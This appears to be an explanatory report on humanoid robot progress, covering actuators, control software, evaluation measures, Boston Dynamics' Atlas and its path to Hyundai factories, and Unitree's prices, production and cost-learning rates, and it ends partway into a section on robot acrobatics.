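# Humanoid Robots: The Pace of Hardware and Software Progress and the Spread of Capable Machines

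## What a humanoid robot is and how its progress is measured

A humanoid robot is a machine with a human-like upper body and arms that walks on legs or, in some counts, rolls on wheels. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces their history from WABOT-1, built at Waseda University in Tokyo in the early 1970s, through Honda's ASIMO (2000) to Boston Dynamics' Atlas (2013). The commercial argument for the shape is that factories, warehouses and tools already fit people, so buyers don't have to rebuild the shop floor. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a survey of factory humanoids in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, repeats that argument but adds that a dedicated welding cell in a car plant is still cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders.

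A capable humanoid robot reliably does a wide range of manual tasks in places that were not part of its training, without a remote operator and at a cost that competes with human labour. No humanoid on sale in December 2026 appears to meet all these conditions. Vedomosti found that the humanoids in factories are mostly still in test projects.

### The body

An actuator is the motor unit that moves a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most actuators include a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* divides actuators into two families. Rotary actuators combine a motor with a compact gearbox and turn the joint directly; they dominate in arms, shoulders, wrists and most of the torso. Linear actuators use a motor to drive a screw that pushes and pulls with much greater force. Designers largely agree on which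 actuators to use in arms but not in legs, where RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) found makers favoring several kinds of gearbox as well as screws.

The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is an example of what parts a humanoid robot has. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 29 joints, three-fingered hands with seven joints each, and a depth camera. A robot's onboard computer normally has to handle vision, motion planning and balance together, but in this experiment the neural network that chose the movements ran on a desktop workstation beside the robot.

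Hands are the weakest part of a humanoid robot. A human hand can move in roughly 20 to 27 independent ways, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and most robot hands fall well short because many of their joints cannot move separately. Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, argues that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. It also has very little sense of touch, whereas human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip.

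McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a battery charge, while work shifts last eight to twelve hours.

### Two layers of software

Most humanoids run two layers of software. The lower layer handles balance and walking, and the upper layer determines where the robot goes and what its hands do. In many recent robots, the upper layer is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements.

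*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how control of a G1 is divided between an upper network and a separate controller. Ten times a second, the upper network takes in camera images and outputs 15 numbers that set the walking and turning speed, the body height, the position of the waist and right arm, and the gripper opening. The separate controller runs 50 times a second and converts the walking and height commands into leg movements. The upper network therefore never controls the 29 joint motors one by one, which makes it far easier to train.

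Walking and handling objects are different problems, mainly because of what the robot touches. A walking robot's feet touch the floor, and engineers can simulate that contact well. They can vary the terrain and the robot's weight at random, train the controller in simulation and then load it into a real machine. A robot's hands touch many kinds of objects, which are harder to simulate. Xue and colleagues point out that a simulator would need the stiffness of every garment and the damping of every cardboard box, and that getting these right may cost more than collecting data on real robots. Handling also requires more precision. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

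Rayyan and colleagues trained their network entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real G1 robot with one simple kind of task. The robot walked up to a target object and grasped it in 73.3% of attempts, in rooms it had not been in before.

A humanoid that walks well can still be dangerous. To keep current humanoids upright, motors put a lot of energy into the legs very quickly, and in a fall that energy goes into whatever is nearby. Brooks notes that a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid.

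### From demonstration to widespread use

News reports often treat quite different achievements as if they were the same event. The stages below separate them.

| Stage | What happens | What it proves | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The maker shows a task under conditions it chooses | The robot can do the task at least once | How often it fails, and whether it works anywhere else |
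| Pilot | A customer tries a limited number of robots on a few tasks at its own site | The robot can work outside the laboratory | Whether the customer would buy more at full price |
| Commercial release | Outside customers can pay for the robot and receive it | A product exists, at a known price | Whether it does useful work |
| Volume production | A factory line turns out thousands of units a year or more | The factory and its suppliers can keep up | What buyers do with the robots |
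| Widespread use | A large share of the firms or households that could use the robot do so | It is worth its cost to ordinary buyers | How much of their work it takes over |

Even a good demonstration shows a robot in a narrow range of conditions. The American company Figure released an uncut hour of video of a humanoid sorting packages with a claimed 95% accuracy, which Rivière and Denain considered notable because most such videos are short and heavily edited. The robot was still about four times slower than a worker, and Figure did not show it handling other kinds of package. Turning a demonstration into a product can also take many years. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars were on roads in 2009 but that people could not buy a ride until 2024.

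Robots do not always go through the stages in order. Unitree has sold humanoids for under $10,000, but McKinsey judges them better suited to research and demonstration than to industry, so their commercial release came before useful industrial work. A robot can also be at different stages for different tasks, so Rivière and Denain grade tasks rather than machines, on a scale from early research to production deployment.

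### The measures

The four most important measures of a humanoid's body are price, runtime on one charge, the number of joints in the hand, and mean time between failures (working hours divided by breakdowns). McKinsey puts the cost of a typical prototype at $150,000 to $500,000 and estimates that it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 to compete with labour in most sectors. Price can differ from cost, since a maker can sell at a loss. Time between failures is the hardest of the four to find. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a report on Kuavo humanoids at a Chinese bearing maker, says the robots have met the required standard for it but gives no figure. Downtime is a partial substitute. IIoT World reported in 2026 that the Chinese maker AGIBOT claims less than 4% downtime for its G2 robot on an electronics line, and more than 140 hours of continuous operation.

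Software progress is usually reported as a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Small differences in this rate have large practical effects. Xiaomi's factory humanoid placed nuts correctly 90.2% of the time in March 2026 and 98% by July, compared with about 99% for people. CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculated that, with one cycle every 76 seconds, the robot at its July rate would fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift and a person fewer than four.

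Interventions per hour should be reported alongside the success rate, because a failure matters more if a person has to come and fix it. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, a wheeled humanoid moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. A rate of exactly 90% would mean six failures an hour. If each one needed a person, an attendant would have to step in every ten minutes on average, and the robot would save little labour.

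A robot can partly make up for being slower than a human by working longer hours. The Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. But even a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work a day if it is kept charged and runs for 20 hours.

Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain regard the lack of transfer as the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it unless a maker has explicitly shown it. Holson gives the example of a robot that handles one sock well but may fail when the table, the lighting and the sock are changed. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data.

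Diffusion is the spread of robots through the firms and households that could use them. Shipments, the number of robots delivered to buyers, are the easiest measure to track. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. The installed base is the number of robots in use at a given time, which is smaller than the total shipped if buyers store robots or wear them out. The economic effect depends on the share of tasks robots do, which can be tiny even where robots are installed. The dozen or so Kuavo robots logged about 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts in a year. That is one part a minute, so the hours are presumably the total for the whole group, an average of fewer than 100 hours per robot.

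### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, shows roughly whether a robot fails at a job because of its body or its software. If a person steering the robot can do the job, the body is good enough and the software is lacking, but if even a skilled person cannot, the body is at fault. Wevolver, an engineering site, recommends teleoperation as a first check for this purpose.

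In the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one commenter argues that robots under human control already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms, so software that controlled them equally well would lead to billions of robots within a few years. Others reply that affordable robot bodies are fragile and slow, and that people remain cheaper for many jobs. Earlier, a roboticist writing in Workplace Insight's *A robot can do amazing things* (2019) saw little evidence that robot bodies could do even a desk job, whatever algorithm controlled them.

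Xue and colleagues in effect ran this test on one simple task. A G1 repeatedly walked between two tables, put down an object, picked up another and turned round. An expert with more than 1,000 hours of practice steering the robot succeeded every time, at 21.4 seconds a cycle, so the robot's body was good enough for the task. The team's own software succeeded in 54 of 59 attempts, at 20.2 seconds a cycle, so most of the software needed for this task now exists. A beginner with about an hour's practice succeeded only 73% of the time. If the team had tested only the beginner, it might have blamed the robot for the operator's failures.

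*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the American robot software company Physical Intelligence, reports the opposite result. The company tested its model on a set of household challenges that Holson had devised, using robot arms with simple grippers rather than a humanoid. Most tasks took under nine hours of new data each, and the average success rate was 52%. Two tasks were impossible regardless of training, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

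The test has limits, and most of them make the robot's body look worse than it is. In *ExtremControl* (2026), raising the delay between operator and robot from 50 to 200 milliseconds cut successful ping-pong returns from 80% to 20%, though stacking cubes only slowed from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. The operator's view also matters: thirty volunteers in *PUPPET* (2026) finished a task in 68.7 seconds with a virtual-reality headset and 95.0 seconds with a flat screen. Controlling a robot remotely is also slower in general than working by hand. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), picking up a pen took 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds with the best remote-control method, although both succeeded in all 40 attempts.

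The operator also usually can't feel what the robot touches. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took four times as long to take a match from a box and light it after her fingertips were numbed. Giving touch back to robot operators has had mixed results. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), touch feedback raised nine participants' success rates on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points, but four of the tasks took longer. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) found no detectable change in completion time on a task for two robots, but could not rule out smaller effects. Touch may be less necessary than it seems. Holson had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone.

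A pass is therefore better evidence than a failure, but it shows only that the body can make the movements. Poor battery life, breakdowns, safety problems or a high price can still keep a robot out of a workplace.

### Why software could outrun bodies

Software could spread in days, while bodies take years. Once a version of the software works, the maker can send it to every compatible robot at almost no cost. Vedomosti describes the hope that a robot that worked as a loader yesterday could feed parts into a machine today and weld tomorrow. A new body needs a design, suppliers of motors and gears, and a factory, and each robot needs its own set of parts. Verdict gives 18 to 24 months as the typical time to develop robot hardware. The British company behind the Erlangen robot cut that to seven months with simulation, but this covers only the design, not building thousands of copies. Physical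 Intelligence could teach its robot a new task with a few hours of data, but the shirt sleeve task requires the next version of the gripper.

Copying software that already works takes days, but inventing it can take as long as building a factory, as Waymo's fifteen years suggest. Copying also takes some work because robots of the same model differ. Xue and colleagues found that camera positions vary from one G1 to the next and drift with use, and they had to correct for this. Above all, an update can only reach robots that already exist and have good enough hands, motors and batteries to use it. How quickly capable robots could spread therefore depends on how many such robots exist when the software arrives.

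## Atlas, from research machine to factory robot

Honda spent three decades on humanoids without selling one as a worker. Its engineers began with a pair of legs in 1986, showed a complete humanoid, the P2, in 1996, and followed it with ASIMO in 2000. ASIMO could climb stairs, run and carry a tray, and Honda toured the world with it. But it performed in prepared settings, and no customer had a job that justified such an expensive machine. A robot that could climb stairs and turn valves would have been useful after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, but ASIMO could not do the work. Honda stopped developing it in 2018 to concentrate on more practical machines, and ASIMO gave its last regular show at a Tokyo science museum in March 2022.

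### The rescue robot

Fukushima also led to the first job proposed for Atlas, search and rescue. Boston Dynamics, an American company known for four-legged robots, had started on humanoids in 2009 by sawing one of its quadrupeds in half, according to The Robot Report. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted humanoids for rescue work, and Boston Dynamics built Atlas at its request and unveiled the robot in 2013, as Freethink's *Boston Dynamics retires dancing Atlas robot* recounts. The first Atlas was hydraulic, with a pump that drove oil under high pressure to the joints. Hydraulics can produce a lot of force in a small joint very quickly, which a robot needs to catch itself when it stumbles.

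The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a series of three increasingly hard competitions over two years. DARPA lent Atlas robots to several teams, which wrote their own software for them, while other teams built their own robots. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each robot had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped from a distance.

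DRC-HUBO, from the Korean university KAIST, beat 22 rivals and finished the course in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. It had wheels on its knees and knelt down to roll whenever it could. Jun Ho Oh, the team's leader, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was not yet stable and that a single error could be catastrophic. An Atlas run by the Florida institute IHMC came second and also completed all eight tasks, as The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korean team wins $2 million to design robots for humanitarian aid* reported, but it fell over during a display after its run. Another Atlas, run by a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, was the only top-scoring robot to get through without a fall or a restart, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

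Several teams used the same Atlas hardware, so the challenge was also a rough test of how much the software mattered. In Robohub's ranking, IHMC's Atlas came second and MIT's sixth. Better hardware can't explain that gap, though skilled operators and luck might. Robohub was encouraged that ten teams scored more than half the available points on a much harder course than in 2013. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called the competition a failure. As a test of rescue robots, it was closer to a failure than a success, since even the winner took three quarters of an hour to complete a short course with people helping it.

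### The acrobatic years

By 2016 Atlas could walk without a cable, open a door and stay upright while someone shoved it with a hockey stick. It later did parkour, dances and backflips. Boston Dynamics acknowledged that this Atlas was a research project and did not try to sell it.

The research was slow even on problems that looked nearly solved. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that a natural-looking walk took 10 to 15 years (machine transcript on transcript.lol). The company had a prototype called Petman in about 2008, and Playter first saw Atlas walk well in about 2022. The improvement was a by-product of a new way of developing the controller.

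Towards the end, work on the hydraulic Atlas turned to factory tasks. In one of its last videos, the robot moved car parts and other products weighing up to 11 kg.

### What electric motors changed

Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in April 2024 and showed an electric one the next day. The old robot was large, used a lot of power and had a limited range of motion. It also leaked, which few factories would tolerate. Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed* noted that the farewell video included several accidents in which fluid gushed out. In *Boston Dynamics' Robert Playter on the New Atlas* (2024), Playter told IEEE Spectrum that the company's work on Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, had taught it that light electric motors could be strong and responsive enough. The electric Atlas was stronger than the hydraulic one.

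That machine was still a prototype. The production version, which Boston Dynamics presented in Las Vegas in January 2026, is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kg. Boston Dynamics (2026) rates it to lift 30 kg repeatedly and 50 kg briefly.

The biggest change is that the new Atlas has fewer different parts. In a webinar on the design, Boston Dynamics' hardware engineers explained that older robots needed a different actuator for almost every location, because each joint had its own limits on space and strength. They said their new actuators have two to five times the performance of anything they could buy, depending on the measure. An actuator that is both small and strong enough for the hip also fits the ankle, so the body needs only two types of motor. The left and right arms are the same part, as are the legs.

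This makes repair much simpler. A factory can keep one spare arm, one spare leg and two kinds of spare motor, and Boston Dynamics claims that a technician can replace any limb in under five minutes. Having only two kinds of motor also helps the engineers find faults. They gave the example of a robot with ten motors of one kind and thirteen of the other. Ten such robots would contain 230 motors, enough to expose problems that would not show up in a handful of motors of each design.

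Sharing parts should also make the robot cheaper to build, since the company orders more of each part. Boston Dynamics has cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80% in moving from prototype to product, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From robot stunts to real work*. The company has not published a price, so it is hard to tell how far Atlas is from McKinsey's target cost of $20,000 to $50,000. One drawback of sharing parts is that a small change to one actuator alters the whole body. When the engineers wanted cooling fins a few millimetres larger, they had to work out how much taller the robot would become.

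Boston Dynamics designed Atlas's battery system around the needs of its customer and owner, the Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group, which eventually wants the robot in general assembly, where the line hardly ever stops. The engineers considered a built-in battery with fast charging, but a whole fleet charging that way would draw too much power. Instead, Atlas carries two batteries and changes them itself in about three minutes. A charge lasts four hours in normal use and two with heavy lifting. Recharging takes an hour and a half, so a spare set should be ready before it is needed.

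The design was still changing after the January launch. The engineers described the current head as the fifth version and expected a sixth and seventh before the product ships, because the head holds the main computer and robots in the laboratory fall all the time. Boston Dynamics has since shown a new hand with four fingers and 13 independent movements, up from seven, according to the Korean-language news site HeadTopics.

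### From written models to learned behaviour

For most of its history, Atlas ran on controllers that engineers wrote by hand. Each contained a mathematical model of the robot's body, including the mass and length of each part and the force each joint could apply. Many times a second, the controller calculated the forces needed to keep the robot upright and on course over the next moments. This approach works well for a backflip but much less well for handling unfamiliar objects, because the model would have to include them too.

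Boston Dynamics replaced parts of this system in stages. According to the company's own history of the robot, the electric Atlas in 2024 used a trained vision model to find parts and a separate, specialised program to grasp them. That October, the company began working with the Toyota Research Institute. The institute was aiming for a single model that could handle many tasks from camera images and verbal instructions, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute Announce Partnership to Advance Robotics Research* (2024).

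In February 2025 Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a second partnership, with the Robotics & AI Institute, on reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries a movement many times, usually in simulation, gets a score for each attempt, and gradually favours the movements that score well. The company later used it to teach Atlas to lift a fridge. Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* describes how the robot adapts as the fridge settles between its torso, arms and hands.

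Boston Dynamics trains Atlas for factory tasks by combining reinforcement learning with human demonstrations. Employees guide the robot with virtual-reality headsets and motion-capture suits, The Decoder reported, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. The company is also working with Google DeepMind to add the lab's foundation models to Atlas. It wants the robot to switch jobs without months of new programming. Boston Dynamics advertises that customers can adapt Atlas to their application in less than a day, which presumably means variations on work it has already learned.

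### Which came first, the body or the software?

The electric body made a product possible because Hyundai can build it, repair it and use it near cars. But developing that body does not seem to explain why the product took so long. Playter told The Robot Report that designing and building a new robot from scratch takes about a year, and Boston Dynamics already knew from Spot that electric motors would work. When IEEE Spectrum asked about the delay, Playter said the company first wanted to be sure that a humanoid could handle a wide range of heavy, awkward objects at a useful speed, and to know which jobs customers would want done. By his account, the company was waiting mostly for software and a customer. However, the new actuators must have taken time as well, and Playter had good reason to present the delay as a choice.

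Software still seems to limit Atlas more than hardware does. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the robot's behaviour, told John Koetsier in *1 on 1 with Atlas director of robot behavior* that Atlas can do much more than the team has got it to do, and that AI and control remain one of the main bottlenecks. He considers balance and walking largely solved. A head of software might be expected to emphasise the hardware's unused potential, and the new hand suggests that the old one was also holding Atlas back. But the hardware engineers make a similar point. They have to design in 2026 for behaviour they hope to see in 2028 and 2030, without knowing which skills will be ready on time. They chose a modular body partly so that they can replace the parts they get wrong.

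### What Hyundai plans

Hyundai intends to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants around the world "over the next few years", according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. The first are due in 2028 at the Metaplant, Hyundai's electric-car factory near Savannah, Georgia. Hyundai confirmed that date in a July 2026 statement, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署 2.5 万台波士顿动力 Atlas 机器人，并建设年产能 3 万台的美国工厂*. The robots will start with parts sequencing, arranging components in the order the assembly line needs them. They are to begin assembling parts by 2030.

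Hyundai also plans an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year. Boston Dynamics repeated that figure in its January press release but gave no date. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai's Georgia plant won't just build cars. It'll assemble robot workers* (2026) reported at the time that the factory would start producing at that rate in 2028. By the autumn the figure had become "up to" 30,000, and the German investor article *Hyundai Aktie* (2026) found no fixed date for the factory. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is producing prototype actuators and aims for full supply in 2028, so the factory could run at full speed that year only if everything went right. At 30,000 a year, it would make all 25,000 robots in ten months and then need other buyers or much larger orders from Hyundai.

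Hyundai's workers may also affect the pace. Kia's union has asked for a dedicated body to protect employees' interests as automation spreads. A Hyundai vice chairman has replied that robot fleets will still need people to run, train and maintain them.

### What Atlas actually does

No Atlas works regularly on a Hyundai production line yet. The robot had its first trial at the Metaplant in autumn 2025, roughly on the schedule Playter had promised in 2024. A research version sorted roof racks on its own, according to The Decoder. This was a pilot, though Boston Dynamics calls it a completed deployment. At the January launch, Atlas walked and waved on stage under remote control, and The Robot Report noted that this was the 2024 prototype rather than the product.

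Boston Dynamics began building the production version of Atlas at its Boston headquarters in January 2026 and committed the whole year's output to Google DeepMind and Hyundai's new Robotics Metaplant Application Center. Each robot takes about a day to build, so the company could make at most a few hundred a year if it finishes them one at a time. It wants to cut the build time to an hour.

The application centre is on the Metaplant site and imitates a car factory, with vehicle bodies, parts racks and workbenches. It began trials in June 2026 and opened fully in September. Robots there practise sequencing parts and preparing materials for delivery to the line, partly remotely controlled by human trainers. A documentary released in September also shows Atlas lifting a wheel and tyre, and two robots working around the same car. Neither company appears to have published how many robots the centre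 has, how often they succeed or how fast they work. Hyundai plans to make the centre about ten times larger in 2027.

Boston Dynamics wants customers to recover the cost of an Atlas within two years. The company says Spot already meets that goal, but it has not released a price for Atlas or any customer's results, so outsiders cannot check whether Atlas does. Hyundai is buying the robots from a company it owns, whereas Figure tested its humanoids at BMW, an outside customer.

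The first test customer outside the car industry is the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which will try Atlas from early 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). GlobalFoundries already uses Spot, a four-legged robot. Two Spots in Singapore have carried out more than 90,000 inspections since April and completed 99% of their missions. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries still have to work out which tasks Atlas could do.

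## Unitree and the fall in the price of robot bodies

Unitree, which the engineer Wang Xingxing founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sells small, cheap humanoids to almost anyone. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, spent more than a decade on Atlas and built the first production robots for its parent company. Unitree has released four two-legged models since 2023 and claims to have shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other maker. It had to disclose its yearly sales and prices in the prospectus it filed in May 2026, before listing its shares in Shanghai that August. Those figures make it possible to check how much cheaper robot bodies have become.

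### From the H1 to the H2

| Model | Launch | Height and weight | Price in yuan | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | August 2023 | 180 cm, 47 kg | 593,400 on average in 2023 | Unitree's first humanoid, with five joints in each leg and four in each arm |
| G1 | May 2024 | 132 cm, 35 kg | From 85,000 | Much smaller, but with more joints: six per leg, five to seven per arm, three in the waist |
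| R1 | July 2025 | 123 cm, 25 kg | From 29,900 | Lighter still, with a head that moves; responds to speech and images |
| H2 | October 2025 | 182 cm, 70 kg | – | Full size again, with 31 joints, including seven in each arm |

The G1 came out only nine months after the H1 and became the first humanoid that Unitree delivered in large numbers. Its starting price is about $12,000, and the cheapest R1, the R1 Air, costs about $4,300. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* puts the price of comparable foreign robots at $30,000 to more than $130,000.

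Unitree's cheapest humanoids, the basic G1 and the R1 Air, can walk, run and dance on command, but owners can't load their own software onto them. Laboratories need the more expensive "EDU" versions, which they can program and fit with extra hardware. This helps explain why the average Unitree humanoid sold for 166,400 yuan in 2025, about twice the G1's starting price.

Unitree's newer models for work are fairly large. The H2 weighs about 50% more than the H1, and Unitree presents it as a body that AI models can use to do jobs. By May 2026 the range also included the G1-D, a humanoid upper body on wheels for workshops, which uses less energy than a walking robot and is less likely to fall over. The most unusual addition is the GD01, a 420 kg machine that can switch between two legs and four. Unitree suggests using it for research and personal transport.

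### Robot dogs, motors and suppliers

Unitree had been selling robot dogs for about six years when it launched the H1. Its first, the Laikago of 2017, used electric motors while Atlas still ran on hydraulics. The dogs then became much cheaper. The Go1 cost 16,000 yuan in 2021, and the Go2 cost 9,997 yuan in 2023. A former US defence technology official and three researchers told Reuters that Unitree's most successful dogs drew on work funded by the US Army, according to The Business Times' *Unitree Robotics surges 629% after US$904 million Shanghai IPO*. The army had published the work openly, and Unitree did nothing improper in using it.

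Robot dogs and humanoids both need compact motors and reducers that can survive thousands of hard landings, batteries that can deliver sudden bursts of power, and software that keeps the body upright. Unitree carried over the joint drives, battery management and control software from its dogs to its H1 humanoid, so the H1 was partly a new arrangement of parts the company already knew how to make.

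Unitree designs its own motors, reducers, hands and laser scanners, so its engineers can make a knee stronger by changing the motor instead of redesigning the leg around an off-the-shelf one. Boston Dynamics also designs its own actuators, but Unitree could spread the cost over years of robot dog sales.

Unitree buys the rest from suppliers, including machined parts, chips and batteries, and outsources routine jobs such as winding motor wire and moulding plastic. It keeps several suppliers for each type of material and shifts orders towards those with better prices. In 2025 its five largest suppliers together accounted for only 22.5% of its spending on materials. About a fifth of that spending still went on imported goods.

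Unitree's factory uses little machinery. The company made 545 humanoids in 2024 and 5,716 in 2025, and the machinery on its books at the end of 2025 had cost about 13 million yuan, less than 1% of that year's revenue. It employed 123 production staff and paid outside firms for extra assembly workers. Workers can move between the robot dog and humanoid lines, and the company says it has no fixed production capacity. So at a few thousand robots a year, Unitree could grow tenfold mostly by hiring. It is unlikely to reach hundreds of thousands that way, and it plans to build automated lines.

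### Sales, profits and buyers

The table combines the prospectus figures with the profit margins on humanoids from Unitree's presentation to investors, as reported in *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026). The last row follows from the two rows above it.

| Humanoids only | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 9 | 537 | 5,511 |
| Sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
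| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Production cost per robot (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,000 | 61,300 |

Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 but counted 5,215 as sold, because some buyers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. News reports often give the first figure as the number sold. Neither figure includes wheeled models.

Unitree's revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.7 billion in 2025. Humanoids brought in just over half of the 2025 revenue, and the gross margin on the company's main business was 60%. Few humanoid makers earn a profit, but Unitree's net profit was 278 million yuan, or 591 million without one-off items, chiefly a large charge for employee shares.

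Unitree has many customers, most of them small. The five largest accounted for only 12% of revenue in 2025. Sales abroad made up 44% of the total, and more than a third of sales came through distributors. Unitree names universities, research institutes, technology companies and independent developers as typical customers. The Standard reported in August 2026 that demand came mostly from universities and government-backed projects, which use the robots for teaching, research and demonstrations. A laboratory wants a robot that it can program and afford to replace if it breaks, and doesn't need one that can replace a worker. The two experiments with G1 robots described earlier are typical uses. But a laboratory may not need more robots the following year, whereas a factory that saves money with ten humanoids has a reason to order many more.

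### How fast is the body really getting cheaper?

The average price fell by 72% in two years. Economists usually compare such falls with Wright's law, which the American engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. It relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling. A learning rate of 20% would mean that the 2,000th robot costs 20% less than the 1,000th.

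Unitree had sold 5 humanoids by the end of 2023 and 5,632 by the end of 2025, which is about ten doublings. If the average price stands in for cost:

b = ln(593,400 / 166,400) / ln(5,632 / 5) = 1.27 / 7.03 ≈ 0.18

Since 2^(−0.18) is about 0.88, the learning rate comes out at 12%.

This figure is based on price, which fell much faster than cost. Unitree's gross profit per humanoid fell from about 520,000 yuan in 2023 to 105,000 in 2025, which accounts for 97% of the fall in price. The cost of making the average robot fell by only 16% and even rose in 2024. Calculated from cost, the learning rate over the two years is a little under 2%.

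That is probably too pessimistic, because the 2023 cost is based on only five robots. Between 2024 and 2025 the average cost fell by 23% while cumulative sales rose from 417 to 5,632, which gives a learning rate of about 7%.

Even this figure reflects changes in the robots as well as in the cost of making them. 郑 notes that the G1 is cheaper both to make and to buy than the H1. Much of that difference comes from size. The turning force needed to hold out a limb grows with its weight and length, so the H1's joints need roughly 1.8 times as much as the G1's if the two robots have similar proportions. Smaller joints need less copper, steel and battery power. If small robots make up a larger share of a company's sales, its average cost per robot will fall even if it hasn't found cheaper ways to make them.

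A hypothetical example shows how much a change in the mix of robots sold can lower the average price. If the H1 always sold for 593,400 yuan and the G1 for 150,000, and the H1's share of sales fell from 100% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, the average price would match Unitree's figures almost exactly, though neither robot had become cheaper. The true shares and prices are surely different, and Unitree's finance chief says that better production methods and cheaper purchasing did cut costs. The newer robots also have more joints than the H1, which biases the comparison toward understating the decline. The average price alone can't separate these effects, which would require data on the cost of one unchanged model over several years.

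Robot dogs offer a steadier comparison. Their average price fell only from 38,300 yuan in 2023 to 30,300 in 2025, but their gross margin rose from 44% to 57%, so the cost of making one fell by 39%, from about 21,500 yuan to 13,100. Counting sales from 2022, when Unitree sold 2,403 dogs according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, the learning rate is about 17%. Including earlier sales would raise the rate. The mix of dogs also changed, so this figure is rough too.

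To halve the cost of its humanoids, Unitree would have to make about 14 times as many in total if costs fell at the dogs' rate, but more than 800 times as many at the humanoids' 7%. The dogs' rate seems the better guess for a humanoid whose design has settled, since the two machines share so many parts, but three years of data from one company are too little for a confident estimate.

A longer comparison gives stronger evidence that robot bodies have become cheaper. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told Hindustan Times that one of his first robots cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent from a big Chinese maker now costs about $50,000. The price fell by about 14% a year for a machine of at least the same quality.

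Unitree's average price in 2025, about $23,000, is already near the bottom of the range that McKinsey thinks humanoids must reach to compete with labour. Yet few Unitree robots are used commercially. Part of the reason is that the G1, at 35 kg, can't do much heavy work, but even a free G1 would be of little use to a factory if it needed an operator to do the job.

### How robots learn to run and dance

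Unitree's robots are best known for their acrobatics. In 2024 an H1 did a backflip, which Unitree says was the first by a full-size electric humanoid. At China's televised Spring Festival gala in February 2026, 24 G1s and an H2 performed martial arts, vaulted over tables and changed formation at up to four metres a second.

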